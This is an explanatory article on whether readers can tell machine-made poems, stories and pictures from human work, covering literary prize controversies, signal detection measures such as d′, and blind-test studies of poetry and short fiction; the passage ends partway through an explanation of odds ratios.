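# Can people tell when a creative work was made by a machine, and does it matter?

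## What it means to tell, and how it is tested

Generative AI models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, pictures or recordings and use them to produce new material on request. Since the early 2020s people have used these models to make poems, stories, pictures and songs, which they have published, sold and entered for prizes. Many readers and viewers say they can feel when a work came from such a model. Experiments can test that claim, but they can't settle whether a work is worth less, or worth something different, because a machine made it.

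Whether people can tell that a machine made a work and whether that matters are independent questions. Even proof that nobody can tell, or a perfect method of telling, would leave open whether a work's origin matters, meaning who or what made it and how. In 2025 a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a fantasy contest held by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an online list of prizes that went to works with known or suspected AI use, the novelist said that generative AI had made a large majority of the text. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and the manga adaptation and changed its rules. The text was the same one readers had voted for, but its origin counted against it. By contrast, the Russian writer Yana Vagner's short story *30–70* won the Valentin Kataev prize in 2025 although it opens with her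 request to an AI assistant and the assistant's response, so readers don't have to detect the AI use.

### Degrees of machine involvement

"Made by a machine" covers a range of working methods. At one end, a model generates everything. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, produced the story *The Land of Machine Memories* in 66 rounds of prompting (typing instructions to an AI). The AI supplied the title, prose, illustrations and pen name. The story took a second prize in a 2023 contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, whose organiser had invited Shen and didn't tell the judges about the experiment. Yu notes that 18 stories shared the second prize and about 90 of some 200 entries won something, which makes the prize weaker evidence of quality than it sounds.

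Further along, a person rewrites what a model generated, or writes the work and includes some machine text. Rie Kudan's novel *Tokyo-to Dojo-to* won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024. *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports that Kudan said after the win that a small portion came verbatim from the chatbot ChatGPT. Kudan first guessed about 5% of the book, but a later figure, which Yu also gives, was about one page in 143, or less than 1%. Even an author who is open about using machine text may not know how much of the work it makes up.

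The machine's smallest role is to name or check something. In 2026, Jiangsu's science writers' association ran a new contest with a separate track for AI-assisted science fiction. The winner, She Xinyu, worked out the story's idea, plot, characters and emotional content alone, then used AI to sift options for the fictional world and look for contradictions. 扬子晚报's *读书周刊｜五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了，它们是这样被评选出来的* (2026), a newspaper interview with the organisers, contrasts this with other entries in the same track that their senders had generated with one click.

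A work is best called "machine-made" when an AI model mostly generated its words, image or sound, and "AI-assisted" when a person wrote or reworked much of the result. The border is vague, and official counts can include works of both kinds. The clearest example is Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which the newspaper company Nikkei founded in 2013 for very short stories with a scientific idea. It was open to non-human authors from the start. The rules for the 13th round require a non-human entrant to have a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact, and refer people who used generative AI to separate instructions on the award's website.

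Nikkei counted 2,107 entries for that round and recognised 491 of them as partly created by AI, according to its press release *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026). The year before, the figures were 1,657 and 93. The AI share rose from under 6% to 23%, and partly AI-created stories accounted for 398 of the 450 additional entries. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix winner, had used AI somewhere in the process.

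Nikkei did not say how it established AI use or what it meant by "partly", and the three winning stories seem to have used AI to very different degrees. Shamizui apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease in the Grand Prix story, *Genome Tower*. En Shijima, who won one of the excellence awards, described working with AI as closer to "choosing" than to "writing". Rino Takinouchi started from ChatGPT's material, fixed its confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added the passages on gene editing. If these accounts, which come from Yu's list, are right, the 491 stories probably range from almost entirely generated to containing a single word from AI, so the figure can't serve as a count of machine-made works. The figure could also be too low if Nikkei relied on entrants to declare their AI use.

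Nikkei announced in *日経「星新一賞」今期で終了のお知らせ* (2026) that the award's 14th round, which drew 2,725 entries, would be the last, saying the prize had to some extent fulfilled its founding purpose. The critic Nozomi Omori, a former member of the selection panel, guessed that the rise in AI entries was one cause, as TechnoEdge reported in *日経「星新一賞」が第14回で終了へ、AI作品も受け付けた理系文学賞に幕* (2026), but the organisers have not said so.

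### Blind tests

Finding out whether people can tell requires a blind test, in which judges see works without learning who made them and say whether each was made by a person or a machine. Unless a file carries a hidden watermark or a signed record of its origin, the judges have only the work itself to go on. The Hoshi prize's rules also withhold all personal information about entrants from its judges, but those judges were picking winners, not sorting stories by origin. The fact that three winners used AI is therefore not evidence that anyone tried to spot machine text and failed.

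Scores need to be compared with chance. In a balanced test, with as many human works as machine-made ones, a judge who flips a coin gets half right on average, but individual scores vary widely. If 1,000 people each judge 20 works by coin flip, about 20 of them will get 15 or more right, and each of those could sincerely claim to be good at spotting machine-made work. They would have to be tested again on new works to separate skill from luck.

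An experiment on photographs shows what a careful test involves. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the United States government in 2024. The machine-made pictures came from generators of that period, such as Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Each real picture was paired with a generated one that fitted the same verbal description, so analysts could not tell them apart by subject matter. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, took a half-hour lesson on typical flaws, and then judged 40 others. Half the group saw one set first and half saw the other first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not look like an effect of the lesson. The researchers excluded judgments on any picture that the analyst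 remembered having seen before. The analysts were right 72% of the time before the lesson, and their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points after it.

An overall percentage like this doesn't show how well a judge recognizes machine-made works and human works separately. The hit rate is the share of machine-made works that a judge calls machine-made, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human works that the judge wrongly calls machine-made. A judge who answers "machine" every time has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. If the test has equal numbers of machine-made and human works, that judge scores 50% without looking at any of them. If nine in ten of the works were machine-made, the same judge would score 90%.

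The analysts' two rates moved by different amounts. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points, so the false-alarm rate fell by the same amount, although with so few analysts the uncertainty ranges from almost zero to nearly 28 points. Training had a different effect in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Kamali and colleagues. Lessons raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on faces from an older type of generator but lowered it by 5 points on real faces.

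### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, separates what a judge can perceive from what the judge is inclined to say. Suppose that every work gives the judge some impression of "machineness", stronger or weaker. Across many human works these impressions form a bell curve, and across many machine-made works they form another, perhaps a little further up the scale. The judge sets a threshold and answers "machine" to everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, with the standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's spread) as the unit. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formula is

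d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its middle, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.9) about 1.28.

Response bias is the judge's general readiness to answer "machine" or "human", and it depends on where the threshold sits. A common measure is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

which is zero for a judge who leans neither way, negative for one who says "machine" readily and positive for one who says it reluctantly.

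Suppose an invented judge reads 50 machine-made stories and 50 human ones, and labels 30 of the machine-made stories and 25 of the human ones "machine". The hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 50%, and the judge gets 55 of 100 answers right. Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.25, and bias (c) is about −0.13, a slight lean towards answering "machine". Two bell curves separated by a d′ of 0.25 share about nine tenths of their area.

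If the same judge then reads a worrying article about AI and lowers the threshold until the hit rate is 90%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 85%. The judge's perception hasn't changed, so d′ stays the same (1.28 − 1.04). The total score falls to between 52% and 53%, even though the hit rate, quoted alone, would make the judge look like an expert.

For the judge who always says "machine", both z values are infinite, so d′ is undefined. Researchers usually adjust the two rates to slightly below 100%, which makes d′ zero in a balanced test. A negative d′ means that judges notice a difference between the two kinds of work but label them the wrong way round.

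The table converts d′ into scores on a balanced test, assuming the two curves have the same width. The last column is for tests in which people see one work of each kind side by side and pick the machine's. That task is easier, so percentages from the two formats aren't directly comparable.

| d′ | Best possible score, one work at a time | Score when choosing within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
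| 0.25 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

By this calculation, the analysts' score of 72% before training corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, if they had no bias toward either answer. The same calculation works for detectors, which are programs that estimate, from the finished work alone, whether a machine made it.

### Four choices that decide a result

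A d′ belongs to a particular test, and the people who design the test have a good deal of influence over it.

Researchers choose the model and what to ask of it. Models from 2022 and 2026 differ in how hard their work is to detect, though a newer model's work is not always harder to catch. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, faces generated by StyleGAN3 had more visible flaws than those from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. Instructions also matter, since the same program may produce both a one-click story and a work that took 66 rounds of prompting. Researchers also distinguish prompted text, which a general chatbot writes from instructions and perhaps a few examples, from the output of a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on a chosen body of text, such as one author's books.

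The choice of human works matters just as much. Masterpieces, magazine fiction and hobbyists' drafts set very different standards, and a judge who recognises a famous poem can answer correctly without detecting anything in the writing. A judge could also score well by subject alone if, for example, the human photographs in a test were mostly crowds and the generated ones mostly portraits. Kamali and colleagues used matched pairs to prevent this.

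A test's result can also depend on whether somebody picked the best outputs. Kamome Ashizawa, who won a Hoshi prize in 2022 with a story written mostly by hand, made 101 stories in three weeks, and Yu describes the other hundred as mostly machine-generated. If Ashizawa had submitted the best of that hundred, the judges would have been assessing the model's writing and a prize-winning writer's taste together. A test that uses unselected outputs measures the model alone, but it may not show much about what reaches the public, since people who hope to publish will normally choose among outputs. Human work is selected too. The author of a published poem chose to keep it and an editor chose to publish it, so a test that compares it with a chatbot's first attempt compares a selected work with an unselected one.

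Finally, researchers choose who judges. Results from students or paid online volunteers may not hold for editors, but professionals are not necessarily better judges. In the image research that Kamali and colleagues review, experience in forensics or facial recognition did not by itself give a reliable advantage.

### One work and many works

Telling two groups of works apart on average is far easier than telling what a single work is. The invented judge with a d′ of 0.25 gets at best 55% of single stories right. If the same judge rates 25 stories from one source for how machine-made each seems and averages the ratings, chance differences between the stories partly cancel out, and the judge will identify the source correctly about 73% of the time. With 100 stories, this rises to about 89%, even though the judge is no better at perceiving any one story. These figures assume that the errors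 on different stories are independent, which is optimistic if the judge has a fixed wrong idea about what machine prose looks like.

So a study can show beyond reasonable doubt that machine-made stories differ as a group from human ones, for example in vocabulary or reader ratings, while a reader judging a single story may still do barely better than chance. Because accusations concern single works, the claim that "AI writing has a recognisable style" may be true of ten thousand stories and still be nearly useless as evidence against one author. How reliably anyone can judge a single work depends on how much the curves for human and machine-made works overlap, and on the base rate, which is the share of machine-made works in the pool the work came from.

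## Poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT

Researchers were testing whether readers could recognize machine-made poems years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *The Pen and the Processor*, a Harvard master's thesis (Béchard, 2025), reports that judges easily picked out the machines' entries in a contest for sonnet-writing programs that Dartmouth College held from 2016 to 2018. Readers had more trouble with GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments with GPT-2 in which readers' accuracy ranged from about 50% to 66%. In one of those experiments (Köbis and Mossink, 2021), human intervention in the machine's poems made little difference to how often readers recognized them as machine-made.

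Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, compared poems by ChatGPT-3.5 with poems by ten famous poets. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, which is a stranger result than the one reported by Forbes and other outlets, that people couldn't tell a chatbot from Shakespeare.

### A score below chance

The ten poets were Chaucer, Shakespeare, the seventeenth-century satirist Samuel Butler, Byron, Dickinson, Whitman, Eliot, Plath, Ginsberg and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. According to Hedrih (2025), in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery took five poems by each from an online database and avoided the most popular. A critic in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry’s Death* doubted that the database was a sound source and noted that Lasky is not in it.

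Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT to write a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five it returned for each, regardless of quality. The human poems, by contrast, had survived decades or centuries of selection by editors and readers.

Porter and Machery recruited 1,634 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw ten poems in random order, five by one named poet and five imitations of that poet, and said whether a human or an AI had written each one. Of the 16,340 judgments, 46.6% were correct.

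Readers scored 46.6%, whereas random guessing over this many judgments would almost always score within one percentage point of 50%. To score reliably below that range, readers must have noticed a real difference between the two kinds of poem and misinterpreted it. Because half the poems were machine-made, the score means that readers called the imitations human about 7 percentage points more often than the real poems. If they had no overall bias towards answering "human" or "machine", their sensitivity (d′) was about −0.17.

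Readers picked up a very small difference between the real poems and the imitations, so "indistinguishable" isn't quite the right word. The result rests on only a hundred poems, and another hundred might have produced a score a little above chance. Still, the errors had a pattern, in that real poets wrote all five poems that readers were least likely to call human. Eliot's *The Boston Evening Transcript*, a short satire on a newspaper's readers, was called human least often.

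### Taking ease for a sign of a human author

In a second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 other people to rate ten of the poems, five written by poets and five generated. They scored each poem on overall quality, rhythm, imagery, sound, beauty, originality and wit, on how moving, profound, lyrical, inspiring and meaningful it was, and on how well it conveyed a theme and an emotion. One group was told that humans had written the poems, another that AI had, and a third was told nothing about their origin, though all three groups rated both kinds.

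According to the journal's press release, people who believed they were reading AI poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who believed the poems were written by humans, regardless of who had actually written them. People given no information about origin rated the imitations higher than the real poems.

Porter and Machery explain the results of both experiments by how easy the imitations are to follow. The imitation of Plath in Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* begins "The air is thick with tension, / My mind a tangled mess", which is clearly about distress on a first reading. Real poems by Plath or Eliot often need several readings, and people who like poetry enjoy them partly because rereading them is rewarding. Most of the participants had neither the time nor the interest to reread them, so they enjoyed the imitations more.

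Readers then misjudge a poem's origin because they expect to prefer human poetry. They take enjoying a poem as a sign that a person wrote it, and when a poem baffles them, they suppose that a machine strung together meaningless words. When explaining their guesses, participants used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the imitations. One participant complained in capitals that a human poem had not come from someone with feelings.

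This account fits the data, but one group guessed whether the poems were human and another rated them, so Porter and Machery had to infer the link between liking a poem and calling it human. Marklová and colleagues tested that link more directly by having the same 126 readers do both with Czech poetry. In March 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4.5 the opening of a published poem, asked for one more stanza, and used whatever it returned. Readers saw either that stanza or the poet's own continuation, never both. They guessed correctly 45.8% of the time, close to Porter and Machery's figure, and confident readers were right no more often than hesitant ones.

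The Czech readers rated how much they liked the stanzas on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging 2.3 for those they thought were human and 1.0 for those they thought were machine-made. Their accuracy in telling the two apart depended on the kind of poem. Half the material was contemporary verse, mostly unrhymed, from the magazine *Psí víno*. In that half, readers thought GPT-4.5's stanzas made much more sense than the poets' (2.49 against 1.61), and only 40.2% of their guesses were correct. The other half was nonsense verse, where the machine's stanzas made barely more sense than the human ones (1.80 against 1.71), and 51.4% of guesses were correct. Readers were wrong more often than right only where the machine's stanzas were much easier to understand, as Porter and Machery's explanation predicts.

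Two kinds of poem can't settle the matter, however. GPT-4.5's contemporary stanzas also rhymed far more often than the originals and struck readers as more serious, and either quality might have misled them. The ratings also don't show which judgment came first. Some readers may have liked a stanza and concluded that a person wrote it, while others may have suspected a machine and rated the stanza lower.

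### Davis's critique

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all fifty of Porter and Machery's imitations and thought them dreadful. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) disputes the word "indistinguishable" mainly on the basis of the poems' form. One imitation of Chaucer merely copied Chaucer. Of the other 49 poems, 47 regularly alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, 42 consist of four-line stanzas, and nearly all rhyme in pairs or on alternate lines. The imitations of Whitman and Ginsberg, who are famous for long unrhymed lines, are in rhymed stanzas too. Porter himself told New Scientist that Dickinson sometimes breaks an expected rhyme on purpose and that the imitations of her never did.

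Davis turned this observation into a rule that classifies a poem as machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly identifies 87.8% of the imitations and 88% of the real poems, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3. A person could apply it without understanding the poems and would do far better than the 1,634 readers did.

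Davis wrote the rule after looking at the poems it sorts, which makes it look more accurate than it is. As a check, Davis applied it to an anthology of 702 poems in English and found that it was right about 85% of them. This confirms that the rule doesn't mislabel too many human poems, but the anthology contains no machine-made poems, so the check can't show how many the rule would catch from another model or prompt. Even so, Davis has shown that the poems contained enough information to tell the two kinds apart. Porter and Machery's readers failed because they had a wrong idea of what ChatGPT's verse looked like in 2024 (and perhaps of what poetry looks like). Davis expected that showing them five examples of each kind beforehand would have raised their scores a great deal, but thought the differences too obvious for the experiment to be worth running.

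Davis also found that three of the imitations copied the poets' own work. One imitation of Chaucer is a passage from the start of *The Canterbury Tales*, one of Byron opens with a line of his, and one of Dickinson begins with a whole stanza of hers. Readers who called these human were partly right, but the experiment counted them as wrong. The copying can't explain the whole result, though. Even if every reader called all three poems human, and half would have done so without the copied lines, the copying would account for only about 3 of the 7 percentage points between the imitations and the real poems.

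The readers' inexperience matters more. Nine in ten read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Neither Porter and Machery nor Marklová and colleagues found a measurable advantage for more experienced readers. But only about 160 of Porter and Machery's readers read poetry more than a few times a year, and only eight people in the Czech sample had a professional background in poetry, so we can learn little about editors or poets from either study.

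The raters' inexperience also limits what their ratings can show about quality. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of 90 poems with the prestige of the venues that published them. The best ranking by non-experts had a correlation of only 0.38 with venue, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Venue is an imperfect measure of quality, since a good magazine can print a bad poem, but these readers' preferences clearly differed from those of editors.

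Readers preferred easier verse before machines wrote any. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I.A. Richards described in *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which students commented on thirteen poems without knowing who had written them. By George Orwell's account, they gave a good deal of praise to a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, while one of them felt only disgust for a sonnet by John Donne. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why people liked the imitations, and grants that someone may reasonably enjoy a cheerful, shallow poem more than a difficult one. Davis disagrees with them about whether such a preference makes the imitations good poems or hard to identify, and has the better case on both points.

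Davis's last complaint is about the choice of poets. Few of the ten wrote for a mass audience, and four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English. Davis suggests that readers would have liked A.E. Housman, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more. That seems likely, but including them would also weaken Davis's rule, because poets like Housman and Parker often wrote in neat rhymed stanzas, which the rule treats as a sign of a machine. If the ease of the imitations misled readers, accessible human poems would remove that false clue without supplying a true one. Scores would then rise towards 50%, but there is no reason to expect them to go much higher.

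### Trained readers and newer models

Béchard's 2024 experiment used different poems and a better model. It paired each of twenty poems, 12 to 16 lines long and written between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries, with a GPT-4 poem based on it. Participants tried to pick the machine's poem from each pair. They were right 59.2% of the time when GPT-4 was given only a short note of the original's subject and length, and 57.9% of the time when it was given a detailed description. For choices within a pair, both figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3. When GPT-4 was given the original and imitated it closely, participants did no better than chance.

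Béchard had also moved the stanza breaks in GPT-4's poems to match the human ones, because the model kept producing four-line stanzas that might have shown which poems were machine-made. Participants might have scored higher without this change. Self-described experts in English did best on the poems for which GPT-4 had the least guidance, but they had no such advantage on the closer imitations.

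A test in Hebrew used readers with more relevant training. For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 as if it were a student in a poetry workshop, introducing a principle, asking for drafts, criticising them and asking for revisions. The model never managed consistent rhyme and metre in Hebrew, so it wrote contemporary free verse, without the regular rhymes that gave away ChatGPT-3.5's English poems. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They called the poets' work human 54% of the time and the machine's work human 52% of the time. The test was small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points in the machine's favour to 18 points in the poets', so the readers may have had some modest skill. But if they had been able to recognise most of the machine's poems,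 the gap would have been larger.

Readers educated in classical Chinese poetry also struggled to tell human poems from machine-made ones. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers who had more than ten years of such education, but were not professional poets, each judged the same 600 poems. They averaged 39 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to human and machine-made poems.

Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, collected English poems by 11 living writers and had three freely downloadable models imitate them from two examples each. Sixteen readers were right 44.7% of the time. This score is similar to Porter and Machery's, but response bias alone could produce it, without readers systematically mistaking one kind of poem for the other, because machine-made poems outnumbered human ones three to one. A reader who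 could see no difference but answered "human" six times in ten would have scored 45%, while one who called everything machine-made would have scored 75%.

The clearest sign that training helps comes from a Korean experiment with a much newer model. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) asked five students of Korean literature to rank the poems in forty sets of three by how naturally human they seemed. Each set had one human poem and two by GPT-5.2, one written with ordinary instructions and the other with extra guidance on form. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so the highest possible score was 80. The human poems averaged 48.8. The GPT-5.2 poems written with ordinary instructions averaged 26.2, and all five judges ranked them last overall.

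In the extra guidance, Park and colleagues told the model to match the length of a human poem, vary its line lengths and line endings, and use fewer of the grammatical endings that join one Korean clause to the next. GPT-5.2's average then rose to 45.0, and one of the five judges ranked its poems above the human ones. The judges were comparing poems within a set, so their scores can't be converted into a hit rate for single poems. But a few simple changes in form removed most of what had made GPT-5.2's poems seem less human to them.

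## Short fiction by people, by prompted chatbots and by models trained on one author

Even a few hundred words of fiction contain characters, a plot and a narrator's voice, any of which might reveal that a machine wrote the story, though stories lack the neat stanzas and rhymes common in ChatGPT's poems. General readers have still been about as bad at telling machine-written stories from human ones as they were with poems. Readers trained in creative writing clearly preferred human prose to a prompted chatbot's, but they preferred the machine's prose when researchers trained the model further on a single author's books.

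### Six stories under true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran three experiments on how people judge short stories. They reported them first in a preprint, *Bot or not*, and then in Judgment and Decision Making in 2026. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People had written three of the stories. ChatGPT had generated the other three, each a version of a human story, according to the Beijing News (2026). Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, and for many readers this was false.

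According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher than human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Ratings of ChatGPT's stories rose by about another 3% when readers believed a person had written them, and the human stories also gained from that label. The highest ratings therefore went to machine-made stories that readers thought were human. People who viewed AI favourably gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI than sceptics did.

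The result about labels is more reliable than the result about quality, because each of the six stories appeared under both labels. The quality comparison used only three human stories and three machine-made ones. About 280 people read each story, which is enough to establish how much readers liked it. But three stories are a tiny sample of what human authors write, and three livelier ones might have reversed the result.

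Sears and Weisberg suspect that ChatGPT's stories benefited from being easier to read. They had plainer language and more explicit themes, whereas the human authors left readers to infer more from the characters and events. Porter and Machery explained the popularity of ChatGPT's poems similarly.

In the other two experiments, 905 adults each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to identify the human one. About 40% chose correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), a news agency report, gave only the lower figure. If each experiment had about 450 participants, guessing would nearly always produce a score between 45% and 55%, so the 52% result is consistent with guessing but the 40% result is too low.

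For choices within a pair, 40% correct corresponds to a d′ of about −0.4. Readers in that experiment noticed something distinctive in ChatGPT's writing and took it for a sign of a human author, as Porter and Machery's readers had done with poems. Sears and Weisberg summarise both experiments as showing that people were no better than chance, which is accurate but omits the difference between the two results. The tasks were much the same, so the choice of stories may explain that difference. Their abstract doesn't specify the version of ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to newer models.

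People did better at picking the human story if they said they knew AI systems well, but not if they said they knew fiction well. Weisberg, quoted in Il Foglio, went further and said that readers with a literary background were less accurate. Both kinds of expertise were self-reported, so the finding may partly reflect who feels confident about AI. Still, knowing how chatbots write plausibly helps more than knowing good writing, since a reader who has seen little machine prose doesn't know what to look for.

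### Students, a famous Italian author and four fantasy novelists

A German experiment avoided the problem of having only a few stories. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 students 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same subjects to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They showed 380 German-speaking adults one story each and did not mention AI until the end of the questionnaire, when the readers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a computer program had written the story.

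Readers' average rating was 4.52 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.23 for the students'. That difference is 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly a d′ of 0.19. At that level, even a reader with the best possible threshold would judge only about 54% of single stories correctly. The true difference could be zero. Both averages were above the midpoint of 4, so readers leaned slightly towards "machine" whoever wrote the story, perhaps because they had just read in the question that AI can write short stories.

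Heavy users of chatbots did somewhat better. The gap between the two kinds of story was 0.56 points among readers one standard deviation above the average in chatbot use, and there was no gap among those one standard deviation below it. This agrees with Sears and Weisberg's finding, although the difference between heavier and lighter users fell just short of statistical significance.

As with Davis's rule for poems, the stories contained evidence that readers didn't know how to use. The students' stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's 318, with so little variation in either set that a rule based on word count alone would have sorted about 97% of them correctly. Readers who saw a single story couldn't know that length mattered, and the difference in length reflects how students and ChatGPT handled this assignment more than it reflects machine prose in general. First-person pronouns such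 as "I" and "my" are a more interesting clue. They made up 2.8% of the students' words and 0.2% of ChatGPT's, which suggests that GPT-3.5 hardly ever told a story in the first person.

Appel and colleagues' results also suggest that many people judge the quality of a text first and infer its origin from that. Their readers rated the stories before anybody mentioned AI, so the question about AI can't have lowered the ratings. Readers who had thought a professional wrote the story were much less likely to suspect a machine afterwards (a correlation of −0.43), and those who had found it absorbing were a little less likely to (−0.18). Some readers may have suspected AI from the start, though, which could have lowered their ratings.

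Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing than those by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), but enjoyed both equally. The model therefore roughly matched amateurs who had 50 minutes to write, which is a much lower standard than published fiction.

Michael Farrell, a translation researcher at IULM University in Milan, compared a newer model, ChatGPT-4o, with the famous author Alberto Moravia. The model generated two stories in Italian that imitated the plot and style of Moravia's *L'incosciente* (1954). *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 69 professional translators tried to tell the generated stories from Moravia's. Nearly as many got the answer exactly backwards as got it right.

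Farrell takes this as a hint that some translators thought the machine wrote better, or more like a person. That may be so, but guessing alone would also produce equal numbers of right and reversed answers. The result would be evidence that translators noticed a real difference, and that some misread it, only if both kinds of answer were more common than guessing would make them.

In January 2025 Farrell gave the same three stories to 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, in northern Italy, without telling them that AI was involved. They scored Moravia's story 6.8 out of 10 on average and the machine's stories 7.3 and 7.4. With so few readers, the differences could easily be due to chance. When asked whether they recognised an author, readers connected the machine's stories with Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, two of Moravia's contemporaries. One reader connected Moravia's story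 with an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby from the reader's description. ChatGPT's imitations may have matched these readers' expectations of mid-century Italian fiction better than Moravia's own story did.

One volunteer identified both machine-made stories. She taught French at a university in Milan and regularly checked students' work for AI use, the kind of practice that seems to have helped the heavier chatbot users in Germany. A detector called Plagramme also distinguished the machine's stories from Moravia's, giving the machine's two AI scores of 94% and 83% and Moravia's a score of 17%.

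In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog (Lawrence, 2025). Some were generated by AI and the others were written by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. Visitors rated each story and guessed who or what wrote it. They couldn't reliably tell the difference and on average preferred the AI stories (PC Gamer, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test*). The visitors were volunteers who had come to a fantasy writer's blog, and the human stories were by people known for long novels. In a similar test two years earlier, six of the eight stories earned three stars or fewer, which Lawrence attributed partly to his followers liking books much more than short stories. The result shows that it is hard to identify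 the author of a 350-word story, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can write better fantasy than Hobb.

### Fifty authors and two ways of imitating them

These experiments all used prompted text, and nearly all the readers lacked literary training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) changed both conditions in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in the United States, where many American novelists train. Three writers imitated each of 50 prize-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, producing 150 excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt.

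The researchers gave the same instructions to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each generated 50 excerpts. These count as prompted text because the models were given the samples in their prompts but had no extra training on the author.

For 30 of the authors, all living, the team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained each copy to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. After enough examples, the copy could take a description of a new scene and write it in something like the author's style. The team excluded the passages on which the writing tasks were based from the training material, and found no passages copied word for word in the models' output.

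Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without being told that either came from a machine, and chose the better-written one. In separate trials, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific.

Trained and general readers together made 10,920 judgments, most of which came from general readers. Going by the study's design, trained readers made only 450 of the judgments about the quality of prompted text and 270 of those about the quality of fine-tuned text.

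### Odds ratios and percentages

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, the odds of that choice are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The odds that they choose the human excerpt are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio divides one by the other. Here it is about 5.4, and with p for the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt, the general formula is

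OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

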